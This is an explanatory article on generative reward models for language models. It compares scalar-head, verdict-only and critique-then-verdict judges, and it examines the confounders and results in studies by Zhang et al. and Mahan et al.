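# Written reasoning and next-token scoring in generative reward models: which one raises accuracy?

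## What are the three kinds of reward model, and what else differs between them?

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers train it on human or machine judgments, then use its scores in place of new judgments because having people grade every answer would be too slow and expensive. In the classic design, the reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Since 2024, several research groups have built generative reward models, which write their judgments in words, and have often reported higher accuracy.

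A generative reward model differs from a classic one in two ways. It gives its score as an ordinary token (a word or piece of a word) of the language model, and it usually writes a critique of the answer first. Either change might explain the higher accuracy, and so might the extra computation that writing takes. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how each kind of model arrives at its score and what else researchers tend to change when they replace one kind with another.

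### What reward models are for

One use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N candidate answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the final answer. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on mathematics and word puzzles, uses this as its main test. All the reward models choose from the same candidates, so any difference in the number of problems solved must come from which candidates they choose.

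The other main use is reinforcement learning. A language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

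Here x is the prompt, y is an answer from the language model π, and r(x,y) is its reward. The KL term measures how much π differs from its starting version, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*.

Selection requires only that the reward model rank answers correctly, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores and on how well the reward model handles answers that keep changing during training. *RRC* (2026) compares a classic and a generative reward model built from the same small Llama model and trained on the same preference data. The generative one ranked answers much better but brought only marginal gains when used as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that, in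 creative writing, judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every model size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the higher-rated story writer in seven of eight matched settings. Those ratings came from a larger verdict-only judge, which may have favored writers trained by judges of the same type. Accuracy is therefore only part of what makes a reward model useful, though it is the part that most claims about critiques concern.

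Reward models are trained on preference data, in which each example is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 such comparisons. At least three people rated each pair on a scale from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their rating in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. Other, cheaper datasets take their labels from a stronger language model or from Reddit upvotes. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so each answer can be labeled correct or incorrect on its own instead of being compared with another.

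### Three ways to produce a score

A language model converts the text so far into a long vector called the hidden state. The final layer, called the language-modeling head, turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token.

A scalar-head model does without that final layer. In its place sits a small new layer, usually a single weighted sum, which turns the hidden state at the end of the answer into one number, r(x,y). The standard training method, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. The model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their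 strengths:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the annotators chose, −log σ(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)). Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged.

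A verdict-only generative judge keeps the language-modeling head. It reads the prompt, the answer and a question q such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and it learns to continue with the right word by next-token prediction, the same training task that produced the language model in the first place. Its score is the probability of the verdict token:

$$r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,q)$$

Using the probability of the word Yes as the score, instead of the word itself, preserves the model's degree of confidence, so it can still rank two answers when it would say Yes to both. Scoring one answer at a time like this is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers together, and the score is the probability of the token A or B.

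A critique-then-verdict judge first writes an assessment c of the answer, token by token, and only then gives its verdict:

$$c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y),\qquad r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c,q)$$

The argument for this design is that writing a critique gives the model one pass through the network per token, whereas a model that writes nothing has to do all its checking in a single pass. Each pass can also build on what the model has already written, such as a recomputed sum or a note that step three contains an error.

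Writing also brings chance into the score. The model samples its critique, so a second run on the same answer may produce a different critique and a different verdict. Majority voting makes use of this. The judge writes K critiques of the same answer and combines the results, either by counting verdicts or by averaging scores:

$$r_K(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c_i,q)$$

Zhang and colleagues use the averaging version but still call it majority voting. The two kinds of model that write no reasoning can't gain from it, because they return the same score every time they're given the same input.

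### One answer, three scores

In an invented example, the prompt is to work out how much rice a dish needs for ten people if it needs 300 grams for four. The answer under review is 750 grams, which is right. A rival answer is 1,200 grams.

The scalar-head model gives the first answer a reward of 1.2 and the rival 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the first answer is σ(0.8), or about 69%. The Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. The loss would be about 1.17 if the two rewards were swapped.

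The verdict-only judge scores the first answer on its own. Its logits are 2.0 for Yes and 0.5 for No. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the score is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82.

The critique-then-verdict judge writes three critiques. The first works out 75 grams per person, multiplies by ten, and leads to a Yes probability of 0.9. The second makes a multiplication error and leads to 0.2. The third is correct and leads to 0.8. The average is 0.63, while counting verdicts would give two Yes verdicts out of three. If the judge had used only one of these critiques, picked at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of rejecting a correct answer.

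The 0.69 is the probability of beating one particular rival, while the other two figures estimate the probability of being correct. The verdict-only judge's 0.82 is the largest of the three, but that doesn't show that it did best. The three kinds can be compared on accuracy, which is how often each model puts the better answer first over many prompts.

*RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), is the benchmark that appears most often in such comparisons. It contains 2,985 prompts in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, and a model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it rates the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing yields 50%.

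Wang and colleagues consider this benchmark outdated because top models exceed 95% and some items contain cues that reveal the preferred answer. In its mathematics items, the chosen answers present the result in one format and the rejected answers in another, so a model could pick the right answer without checking the mathematics. The successor from Malik and colleagues asks for the one correct answer among four in most of its categories, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

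### Two factors and four cells

The three kinds of reward model differ in where the score comes from and whether a critique comes before it. These two differences allow four combinations.

| | Score from a scalar head | Score from a verdict token |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Scalar-head model | Verdict-only generative judge |
| Critique first | Critique-then-scalar model | Critique-then-verdict judge |

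The last kind in the table is the critique-then-scalar model, in which a scalar head scores an answer using a written critique. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built one as a single model with a language-modeling head that writes a critique c and a scalar head that then computes r(x,y,c). *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a version with two networks, one that writes the reasoning and a copy with a scalar head that uses the reasoning to score the answers. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), separate language models write the critiques, both in training and in use, and the scalar-head model only reads them.

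A comparison within a row measures the effect of the head, because the amount of text stays the same and only the source of the score changes. A comparison within a column measures the effect of the text. Papers often highlight the diagonal comparison, between a scalar-head model and a critique-then-verdict judge, which changes both the head and the text.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the scalar-head model reaches 70% accuracy, the verdict-only judge 72%, the critique-then-scalar model 75% and the critique-then-verdict judge 78%. The first and last models differ by 8 points, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the critique and how much from replacing the scalar head with a verdict token. If the head is replaced first, that change adds 2 points and the critique adds 6. If the critique is added first, it adds 5 points and replacing the head adds 3. The effect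 of the critique therefore depends on the type of output, and a careful paper would say which type it used to measure that effect.

A verdict-only judge usually computes the same kind of function as a scalar head. When only Yes and No matter, its score equals σ(z_Yes − z_No), where each z is a logit. In the usual architecture, each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the difference between two logits is too. The main difference is that a scalar head typically starts with random weights, while the weights for Yes and No already reflect what the language model has learned about those words. Some baselines fall between the two. The "discriminative" model in *Generative Verifiers* has no added layer and computes its score by applying σ to the logit of one special vocabulary token.

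### What else changes from one model to the next

In a matched comparison, the models have the same base model and training labels and differ in one stated respect. Few published comparisons along the diagonal meet that standard. The problem affects research on reward models generally. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn that data, training algorithm and sampling procedure all interact with the design of the reward, which makes reported gains hard to interpret and harder to reproduce. In comparisons of generative and classic reward models, the usual confounders are the following.

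**Input.** The generative judges of Mahan and colleagues take two answers together, while their Bradley-Terry model scores each answer alone. Having both answers can help a judge detect errors. If two solutions to an arithmetic problem end in different numbers, at least one of them is wrong, but a model that scores each answer alone can't use that disagreement. However, a pairwise verdict may depend on which answer comes first, and comparing every pair among 32 candidates takes 496 judgments instead of 32.

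**Loss.** Scalar-head models usually train on the Bradley-Terry loss, verdict-only judges on next-token prediction, and recent critique-writing judges on reinforcement learning. The choice of loss matters even among models that have the same head and write no text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) was the first to compare Bradley-Terry training on matched data with regression, which trains the model to predict an absolute rating. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the two came out about equal in that comparison, which used models of roughly 70 billion parameters. In its own experiments on a range of models, regression did better by a wide margin, though the margin was smaller with stronger base models. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), models trained with a plain classification loss also generally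 beat Bradley-Terry models.

The training method can matter far more for models that write out their reasoning. Raychev and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in several ways, keeping the format the same. Before training, it agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. They trained their verdict-only judges on ordinary supervised examples, and they say their comparison of the two kinds of judge is between training pipelines and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

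Generative reward models often train on an additional text-generation loss. Zhang and colleagues train their model to write correct solutions as well as judge them, and report that this improves its judging whether or not it writes critiques. Ankner and colleagues train their model to write critiques and to score at the same time. The classic baselines in both papers train only on scoring. An improvement over them might therefore come from the extra training in writing, and might remain even if the model stopped writing critiques when it scores.

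**Information from a teacher.** Ankner and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct write the training critiques for reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used a model no stronger than the one whose solutions were being judged, but showed it a reference solution that reached the correct answer. The trained judge sees no reference solution when in use, but it has learned from critiques that drew on one. A critique that names the faulty step contains much more information than the single bit in a correct-or-incorrect label, and the scalar-head baseline is trained without these critiques.

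**Number of votes.** Zhang and colleagues and Mahan and colleagues both use 32 critiques per judgment as the standard setting when reporting results for their critique-writing judges. According to Wang and colleagues, a judgment with one critique takes more than 100 times the computation of a scalar-head model, so a judgment with 32 critiques takes more than 3,200 times as much.

**Tuning effort.** A method with more settings to adjust gets more attempts at a good result, which can make it look better than an equally good method with fewer. Ankner and colleagues searched over learning rates and training lengths for both kinds of model, and over one further setting for the critique-writing kind only. Zhang and colleagues searched more settings for their discriminative baseline than for their generative judges, which could favor the baseline. However, the learning rate they chose for the baseline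 was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

**Starting model.** Some language models are poor at writing critiques, and researchers then switch to another one for the generative half of the comparison.

### How a confound passes for reasoning

Suppose a laboratory trains two judges from the same base model on the same 50,000 labeled pairs. The verdict-only judge reaches 74% accuracy and the critique-then-verdict judge reaches 78%, so the laboratory announces that reasoning adds four points. In an appendix, it notes that the second figure averages over 32 critiques per judgment. When someone reruns that judge with one critique per judgment, it gets 74%, the same as the verdict-only judge. All four points therefore came from averaging out noise that the critiques had introduced. A user who wants the most accurate judge and can afford it may not mind that the laboratory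 got the cause wrong, but anyone who believed the announcement and ran the judge with one critique to save money would be paying for text that didn't improve accuracy.

Something similar happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their scalar-head models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That model did not work as a starting point for the generative version, so they used reinforcement learning to train a 49-billion-parameter model that had already been trained in reasoning. The best generative model beat the best scalar-head model by 84.2% to 82.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers with subtle errors, and by 75.1% to 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence for writing a critique before scoring.

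They may be right, but the starting model and the loss changed along with the critique. The scores by subject don't show which change was responsible either. With the same multilingual training data, the generative model scored more than nine points higher than the scalar-head model on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and nine points lower on the chat part. The mathematics score would be higher if critiques help with calculation, but also if the 49-billion-parameter model was better at mathematics to begin with.

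Voting also raised the generative model's accuracy. On JudgeBench, it scored 73.4% with a single critique and 77.1% with a vote over 32 critiques. A scalar-head model trained on the same English data scored 73.7%.

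## What happened when all three were trained on the same data?

In separate 2024 studies, Zhang et al. and Mahan et al. each trained a classic reward model, a verdict-only generative judge and a critique-then-verdict judge from the same base model and labels. In both studies, a judge that wrote critiques did best on problems unlike those it had trained on. Their results differ on how much replacing the classic reward head with next-token scoring contributes to the gain.

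Both papers tested their models in-distribution, on new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, on examples from a different source. The three kinds of model sometimes rank differently on the two tests.

### Two ways to set up the comparison

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Two of them are string puzzles. Last-letter concatenation involves joining the last letters of a list of names, and word sorting involves putting words in alphabetical order. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, attempted the puzzles many times. The researchers trained judges from the same model on about 50,000 labeled attempts at the first puzzle and 100,000 at the second. The training lists had two to four words, while the test lists were longer, with six names for concatenation and five words for sorting.

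The third task was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable Google model, wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. The researchers sampled up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem and used them to train judges based on Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the judges on new GSM8K problems and then, without training them further, on 500 competition problems from a harder dataset called MATH and on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

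All three kinds of judge in this study read one solution at a time. The discriminative model outputs a number r between 0 and 1, and its loss is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one. For the string puzzles, a program wrote error-free critiques to train the critique-then-verdict judge. Given the names Jacob and Vivian, for example, the program spelled out each name letter by letter and checked whether the proposed letter was the last one. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a reference solution and wrote the critiques.

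Mahan and colleagues studied preferences between two answers. They started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained it on one of two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and UltraInteract covers mathematics, code and logic problems that take several steps. They used RewardBench as the out-of-distribution test for both.

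The researchers trained their classic model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored each answer alone through a new linear layer. They also trained PairRM, an existing design that reads both answers together and returns a score. The generative judges also read both answers, but gave their verdict as A or B. The best critique-then-verdict judge was trained on its own explanations with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. To see what training added, the researchers also ran the Llama model as a judge without further training.

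### Changing the output without adding a critique

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the verdict-only judge did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better, depending on the task. On the MATH problems, it did better at all three model sizes.

That small advantage might come from the generative judges' extra training in writing correct solutions rather than from the verdict token. When the researchers removed this training, both kinds of generative judge became less accurate on every task.

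The discriminative model was also unusually similar to the model it was compared with, since neither had a newly added layer and both were trained on a classification loss. We should expect them to perform about equally, so we learn little from their near-tie about the scalar head that most classic reward models have.

Mahan and colleagues did use such a head. The table gives their main accuracy figures in percent. Scores for judges that write explanations come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

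| Model | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench reasoning items, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scalar head | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 70.8 |
| Verdict-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Untrained Llama, explaining first | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
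| Critique-then-verdict judge, DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

For both datasets, the models that wrote no reasoning were about equally accurate in-distribution. Training on the labels mattered far more than how a model expressed its score. The untrained Llama model, prompted to answer only A or B, was right on 52.3% of UltraFeedback pairs, barely better than chance. Training it to answer in the same way raised its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

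The choice of model mattered much more on out-of-distribution data. After training on UltraInteract, the verdict-only judge got 70.8% of RewardBench's reasoning items right, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. A model that scores well below 50% has learned to favor some property that is more common among the rejected answers.

One possible cause is that the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench's mathematics items differ in format. If training on UltraInteract had made the model favor the format of the rejected answers, it would get those items wrong regardless of the mathematics. Mahan and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

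One study finds that the verdict token makes almost no difference, and the other finds a difference of more than 20 points on one test. But the two comparisons changed different things.

| | Gemma judges (Zhang) | Llama judges (Mahan) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the classic model's score | Logit of a special vocabulary token | New linear layer |
| Loss of the classic model | Classification as correct or incorrect | Bradley-Terry |
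| What the classic model reads | One answer | One answer |
| What the verdict-only judge reads | One answer | Two answers |
| Extra training for the verdict-only judge | Writing correct solutions | None |
| Verdict-only judge's lead | None or slight | None in-distribution, over 20 points on unfamiliar reasoning items |

The difference in input is an obvious possible explanation for the Llama judge's lead. Zhang and colleagues gave the classic model and the verdict-only judge one answer at a time and found little difference between them, as we would expect if most of that lead came from reading both answers.

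PairRM allows a rough test of this explanation, because it also reads both answers and writes nothing. The verdict-only judge beat PairRM on RewardBench after training on either dataset, though for UltraInteract the comparison covers only the reasoning items. If pairwise input were enough, PairRM should have generalized as well as the judge. The in-distribution results also count against the explanation, because the Bradley-Terry model matched the two pairwise models there, even though seeing both answers should help on familiar pairs too.

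Pairwise input may still account for part of the lead. PairRM was not the weaker design in every category, since it scored 81.8% on RewardBench's Safety items, the highest of the models without critiques. Mahan and colleagues did not train a verdict-only judge on UltraInteract that reads one answer at a time, which would be needed to measure how much the pairwise input contributed.

The remaining possible causes are the new layer, the Bradley-Terry loss, or both. If the new layer started from random weights, as such layers usually do, that would explain why the models differ only on unfamiliar data. It would also predict a small difference in Zhang and colleagues' study, where neither model had a new layer. The two studies are therefore compatible, and I think they measured different changes under the same name.

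### What the critiques added

The most quoted results from Zhang and colleagues are for the judge that writes critiques. When it chose among the candidates, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% on the string puzzles, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH. Even a perfect judge would do only slightly better on the string puzzles, because it could not pick a correct answer when all the candidates were wrong.

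The lower number in each pair is the success rate of a single solution with no judge, so these gains include whatever any competent judge would add. The MMLU results also include the discriminative model, which makes it possible to separate the gain from having a judge from the gain due to the type of judge. All the judges had trained only on grade-school problems, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

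| MMLU subject | Single solution | Chosen by discriminative model | Chosen by critique-then-verdict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 53.5% with the critique judge, a gain of 15.6 points, compared with 12.1 points for the discriminative model. In high school mathematics, the gains were 23.9 and 22.6 points, respectively. The critique judge's lead over the discriminative model ranged from half a point in the easiest subject to 3.5 points in abstract algebra. Its lead was larger on MATH, where it needed about five candidate solutions to do as well as the discriminative model did with 32.

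These comparisons between a discriminative model and a critique-writing judge change two things at once, adding both next-token scoring and written reasoning. The verdict-only judge performed about as well as the discriminative model, so most of the critique-writing judge's lead must have come from the critiques. Extra practice in writing solutions can't explain that lead, because both generative judges had it.

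In one GSM8K example, the critique-writing judge caught an error that the discriminative model missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. The solution under review treats $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The critique-writing judge calculated that the bundle costs $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

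The judge trained on critiques had two other advantages. First, its standard result averages over 32 critiques per solution, although a single critique was enough to beat the discriminative model on college mathematics. Second, its training critiques contained information that the other judges didn't get. On the string puzzles, the critiques spelled out a correct checking procedure step by step, while the other judges saw only whether each answer was right. Zhang and colleagues present these puzzles as an ideal case with no errors in the critiques. The jump to 45.3% shows how well a judge can do after learning a reliable procedure, but most real tasks don't offer one. On GSM8K, the critiques were fallible, but they drew on a reference solution that the other judges never saw.

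Mahan and colleagues' best judge did not have that second advantage, because it learned only from explanations it had written itself. In-distribution, it matched the models that write no critique on UltraFeedback and trailed them by about four points on UltraInteract. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored three points higher than the verdict-only judge on RewardBench, but it scored only 78.5% when it wrote just one explanation per item.

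Most of those three points came from the Safety category, where the reasoning judge reached 91.0%, at least 9.2 points above every model that wrote no reasoning. In the other three categories, the verdict-only judge was about level with it. If the overall score is a plain average of the four categories, Safety accounts for at least 2.3 of the three points. Writing out its reasons may have let the judge use what Llama had already learned about harmful requests. That is more likely than the judge having learned much about safety from UltraFeedback, which concentrates on following general instructions.

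The results after training on UltraInteract fit that explanation. On RewardBench's reasoning items, the untrained Llama model scored 76.6% when it wrote an explanation first, higher than any model trained on UltraInteract without explanations. On the remaining categories, it had the highest score of any model, 78.0%, and the DPO-trained judge scored 75.0%. Training without explanations seems to have limited the models to the kind of problem they trained on, while training with explanations limited them much less.

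The judge trained with DPO also scored more than ten points above the untrained model on the reasoning items, so it did more than preserve old knowledge. It beat the verdict-only judge on those items by 16.4 points, the largest advantage for written reasoning in either study. But the verdict-only judge, which writes no reasoning, beat the Bradley-Terry model by even more, over 20 points.

These comparisons are also confounded by training method, because the verdict-only judge was trained with ordinary supervised learning and the successful reasoning judge with DPO. Mahan and colleagues trained other reasoning judges with supervised learning, which allows a closer comparison. Those judges did not beat the verdict-only judge on UltraFeedback or RewardBench.

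### Why the training of the critiques mattered

Three of the recipes differ mainly in where the explanations came from and how the judge learned from them. The table gives each recipe's accuracy after three rounds of training, with 32 votes. The RewardBench figures cover all categories.

| Training of the reasoning judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
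|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on its own explanations | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| DPO, on its own explanations | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Supervised, on explanations written with the answer known | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

The first recipe follows the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method. The model reads two answers, writes an explanation and gives a verdict. The researchers keep the explanations that led to the right verdict, train the model to imitate them, and repeat the process with the newly trained model on another third of the data. This did not raise accuracy on UltraFeedback, where the model scored 67.8% before training and 67.4% after three rounds.

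One weakness of the method is that a wrong explanation can end in the right verdict and pass the filter, since a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues considered the same approach for GSM8K and rejected it for this reason, noting that the explanations were often poor even after filtering. Suppose a model can judge 36% of the pairs and guesses on the other 64%. It would be right 68% of the time, about as often as the untrained Llama model. Of the explanations that pass the filter, 32 out of every 68, or nearly half, would have ended in a lucky guess.

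Another weakness is that the model trains only on texts it could already write. Imitating them makes it more likely to keep writing the same way. The training data excludes the cases it got wrong, so the model can't learn from them which patterns led to the errors.

DPO puts those cases to use. Each training example contains two explanations of the same pair of answers, one that led to the right verdict and one that led to the wrong verdict. In simplified notation, the loss is

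$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_w,v_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_w,v_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_l,v_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_l,v_l)}\right)$$

Here c_w is the explanation that led to the right verdict v_w, and c_l is the one that led to the wrong verdict v_l. The judge in training is π, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. The loss falls when the successful explanation becomes more probable, relative to that copy, than the unsuccessful one. Whatever the two have in common, such as a polite opening or a summary of the answers, cancels out. Lucky guesses still enter the training data, but training now discourages bad explanations as well as encouraging good ones.

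In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer names two, and the other names three in a fuller sentence. The untrained model repeatedly praises the second answer for its detail and chooses it. The judge trained with DPO also mentions the extra detail, but it points out that the user asked for two animals and chooses the first answer.

Raychev and colleagues later saw the same failure of self-imitation in creative writing. STaR added only 0.7 points to the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter judge, far less than reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong verdicts. But on UltraInteract, Mahan and colleagues' supervised recipe raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.1%, possibly because problems in mathematics and code contain definite errors, so an explanation that reaches the right verdict is more likely to be one that identifies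 an error. The gain did not carry over to RewardBench, where the same judge scored below the untrained model.

For cases the model gets wrong, the third recipe tells it which response won and asks it to explain why that response is better. The model is then trained to produce the explanation and the verdict without the hint. In-distribution, this worked as well as DPO. On RewardBench, it did worse than no training, and its score fell with every round. After training on UltraInteract, the score was 68.6% in the first round, 61.4% in the second, and 58.2% in the third.

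Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were off-policy, meaning unlike what the judge would have written itself. The judge could learn to reproduce them for familiar problems, but on new problems it would write explanations unlike those it was trained on, and its verdicts would be less accurate.

Their experiments with other teachers offer some support. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for the first round of supervised training on UltraFeedback, the judge scored 62.9% in-distribution and 69.6% on RewardBench, both below the untrained model. Two more rounds of training on its own explanations raised those scores to 71.7% and 78.3%. A judge trained only on GPT-4's explanations scored 62.6% and 70.5%.

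When the larger Llama-3.1-70B was the first teacher, the judge instead got worse as it trained on its own explanations. Its RewardBench score fell from 77.1% after the first round to 68.8% and then 63.4%, so off-policy training can't be the whole problem.

The learning rate may also explain why the judge in the third recipe scored well on familiar data but increasingly poorly elsewhere. Mahan and colleagues trained it at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate they used for the other two, and larger updates can overwrite more of what a model learned earlier. Separating the effect of the explanations from that of the learning rate would require a run at the lower rate.

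The form of the explanations may also matter. Explanations written to defend a known winner need not weigh the two answers first, so a judge trained to imitate them may learn to choose a winner first and justify the choice afterward. Such a judge would behave much like a verdict-only one, and on UltraInteract it nearly did. It was accurate on familiar pairs but transferred poorly, and using 32 votes instead of one added only 0.4 points, which suggests that its verdicts hardly depended on what it wrote. On UltraFeedback, voting added two points, so the resemblance was weaker there.

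Zhang and colleagues' results make it harder to blame hints or text from another model in general. Their Gemma judges learned from critiques that Gemini had written with a correct solution in view, and what they learned still transferred from grade-school problems to competition mathematics. But Gemini's instructions were different. It had to grade the solution step by step, using the reference to find any faulty step, and give its verdict at the end, so the critiques followed the order in which the judge would have to work. The researchers discarded critiques with the wrong verdict, and dropped all of a solution's critiques unless more than half agreed with the automatic answer checker. Critiques written with a reference produced markedly better judges than those written without one, and several critiques per solution worked better than one, perhaps because their individual errors averaged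 out. The transfer was also less demanding, since both the training and the test problems were mathematical, while the Llama judges were trained on general requests or technical problems and tested on chat, safety and code in RewardBench.

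## Does scoring with the language-modeling head help when nothing is written first?

When a judge writes nothing before its verdict, replacing the scalar head with a verdict token changes little by itself. Both outputs come from almost the same calculation, and when both models read one answer at a time, neither is consistently more accurate. In several later experiments, verdict-only judges lead by a few points on unfamiliar data, but they read both answers together while the scalar-head models read each one alone. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Mahan and colleagues differed in the same way.

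### From the Yes token to a scalar head

Let h be the hidden state at the point where the judge is about to give its verdict. The language-modeling head stores a vector w for every token and computes that token's logit as the product w·h (multiply matching entries, then add). The softmax then gives

$$p(\text{Yes})=\frac{e^{w_{\text{Yes}}\cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{w_v\cdot h}}$$

If we count only the probability on Yes and No, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

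$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}})\cdot h}}=\sigma(u\cdot h),\qquad u=w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}}$$

A scalar head also computes u·h, with its own vector u. Because σ is an increasing function, applying it never changes which of two answers ranks higher.

Suppose the hidden state has only three entries, (1, 0.5, 2), and the vectors are (1.2, −0.3, 0.5) for Yes and (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) for No. The logits are 2.05 and 0.6, which differ by 1.45. Subtracting the No vector from the Yes vector gives (1.0, −0.7, 0.4), and a scalar head with those weights also returns 1.45. The Yes probability is σ(1.45), or about 0.81.

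The match is slightly less exact for a judge that uses the raw probability of Yes, because any probability on words other than Yes and No lowers the score. Training on Yes and No usually makes that probability negligible.

A verdict-only judge is therefore a scalar-head model whose weight vector u starts as the difference between the Yes and No vectors. This could matter early in training, because the gradient that reaches the rest of the network through the head is proportional to u. A random u pushes the hidden states in an arbitrary direction until the head has learned something, while the difference between the Yes and No vectors at least points along a direction that the language model already uses to separate agreement from disagreement.

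Judges that score with the language-modeling head usually differ from scalar-head models in other ways that don't depend on the head. The judge's input ends with a question that specifies what the network should compute. A scalar-head model could take the same question as input but normally doesn't. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard scalar-head recipe, which uses only the output at the last token, usually an end-of-text marker.

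The loss usually changes too. Suppose two good answers to a creative request have scores u·h of 3 (chosen) and 2 (rejected). The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(1), or only 0.31, because the chosen answer already scores higher. Next-token training on Yes for the chosen answer and No for the rejected one gives a loss of −log σ(3) − log σ(−2), or 2.18. Nearly all of that comes from the rejected answer, which training pushes toward No only because the other answer was better.

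*Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, points out a further problem for judges that give a grade instead of Yes or No. Next-token training treats the grades as unrelated categories, so if the right grade is 5, it penalizes a prediction of 4 about as much as a prediction of 1. This objection doesn't apply to Yes/No judges, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

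### Two rewards from one language-modeling head

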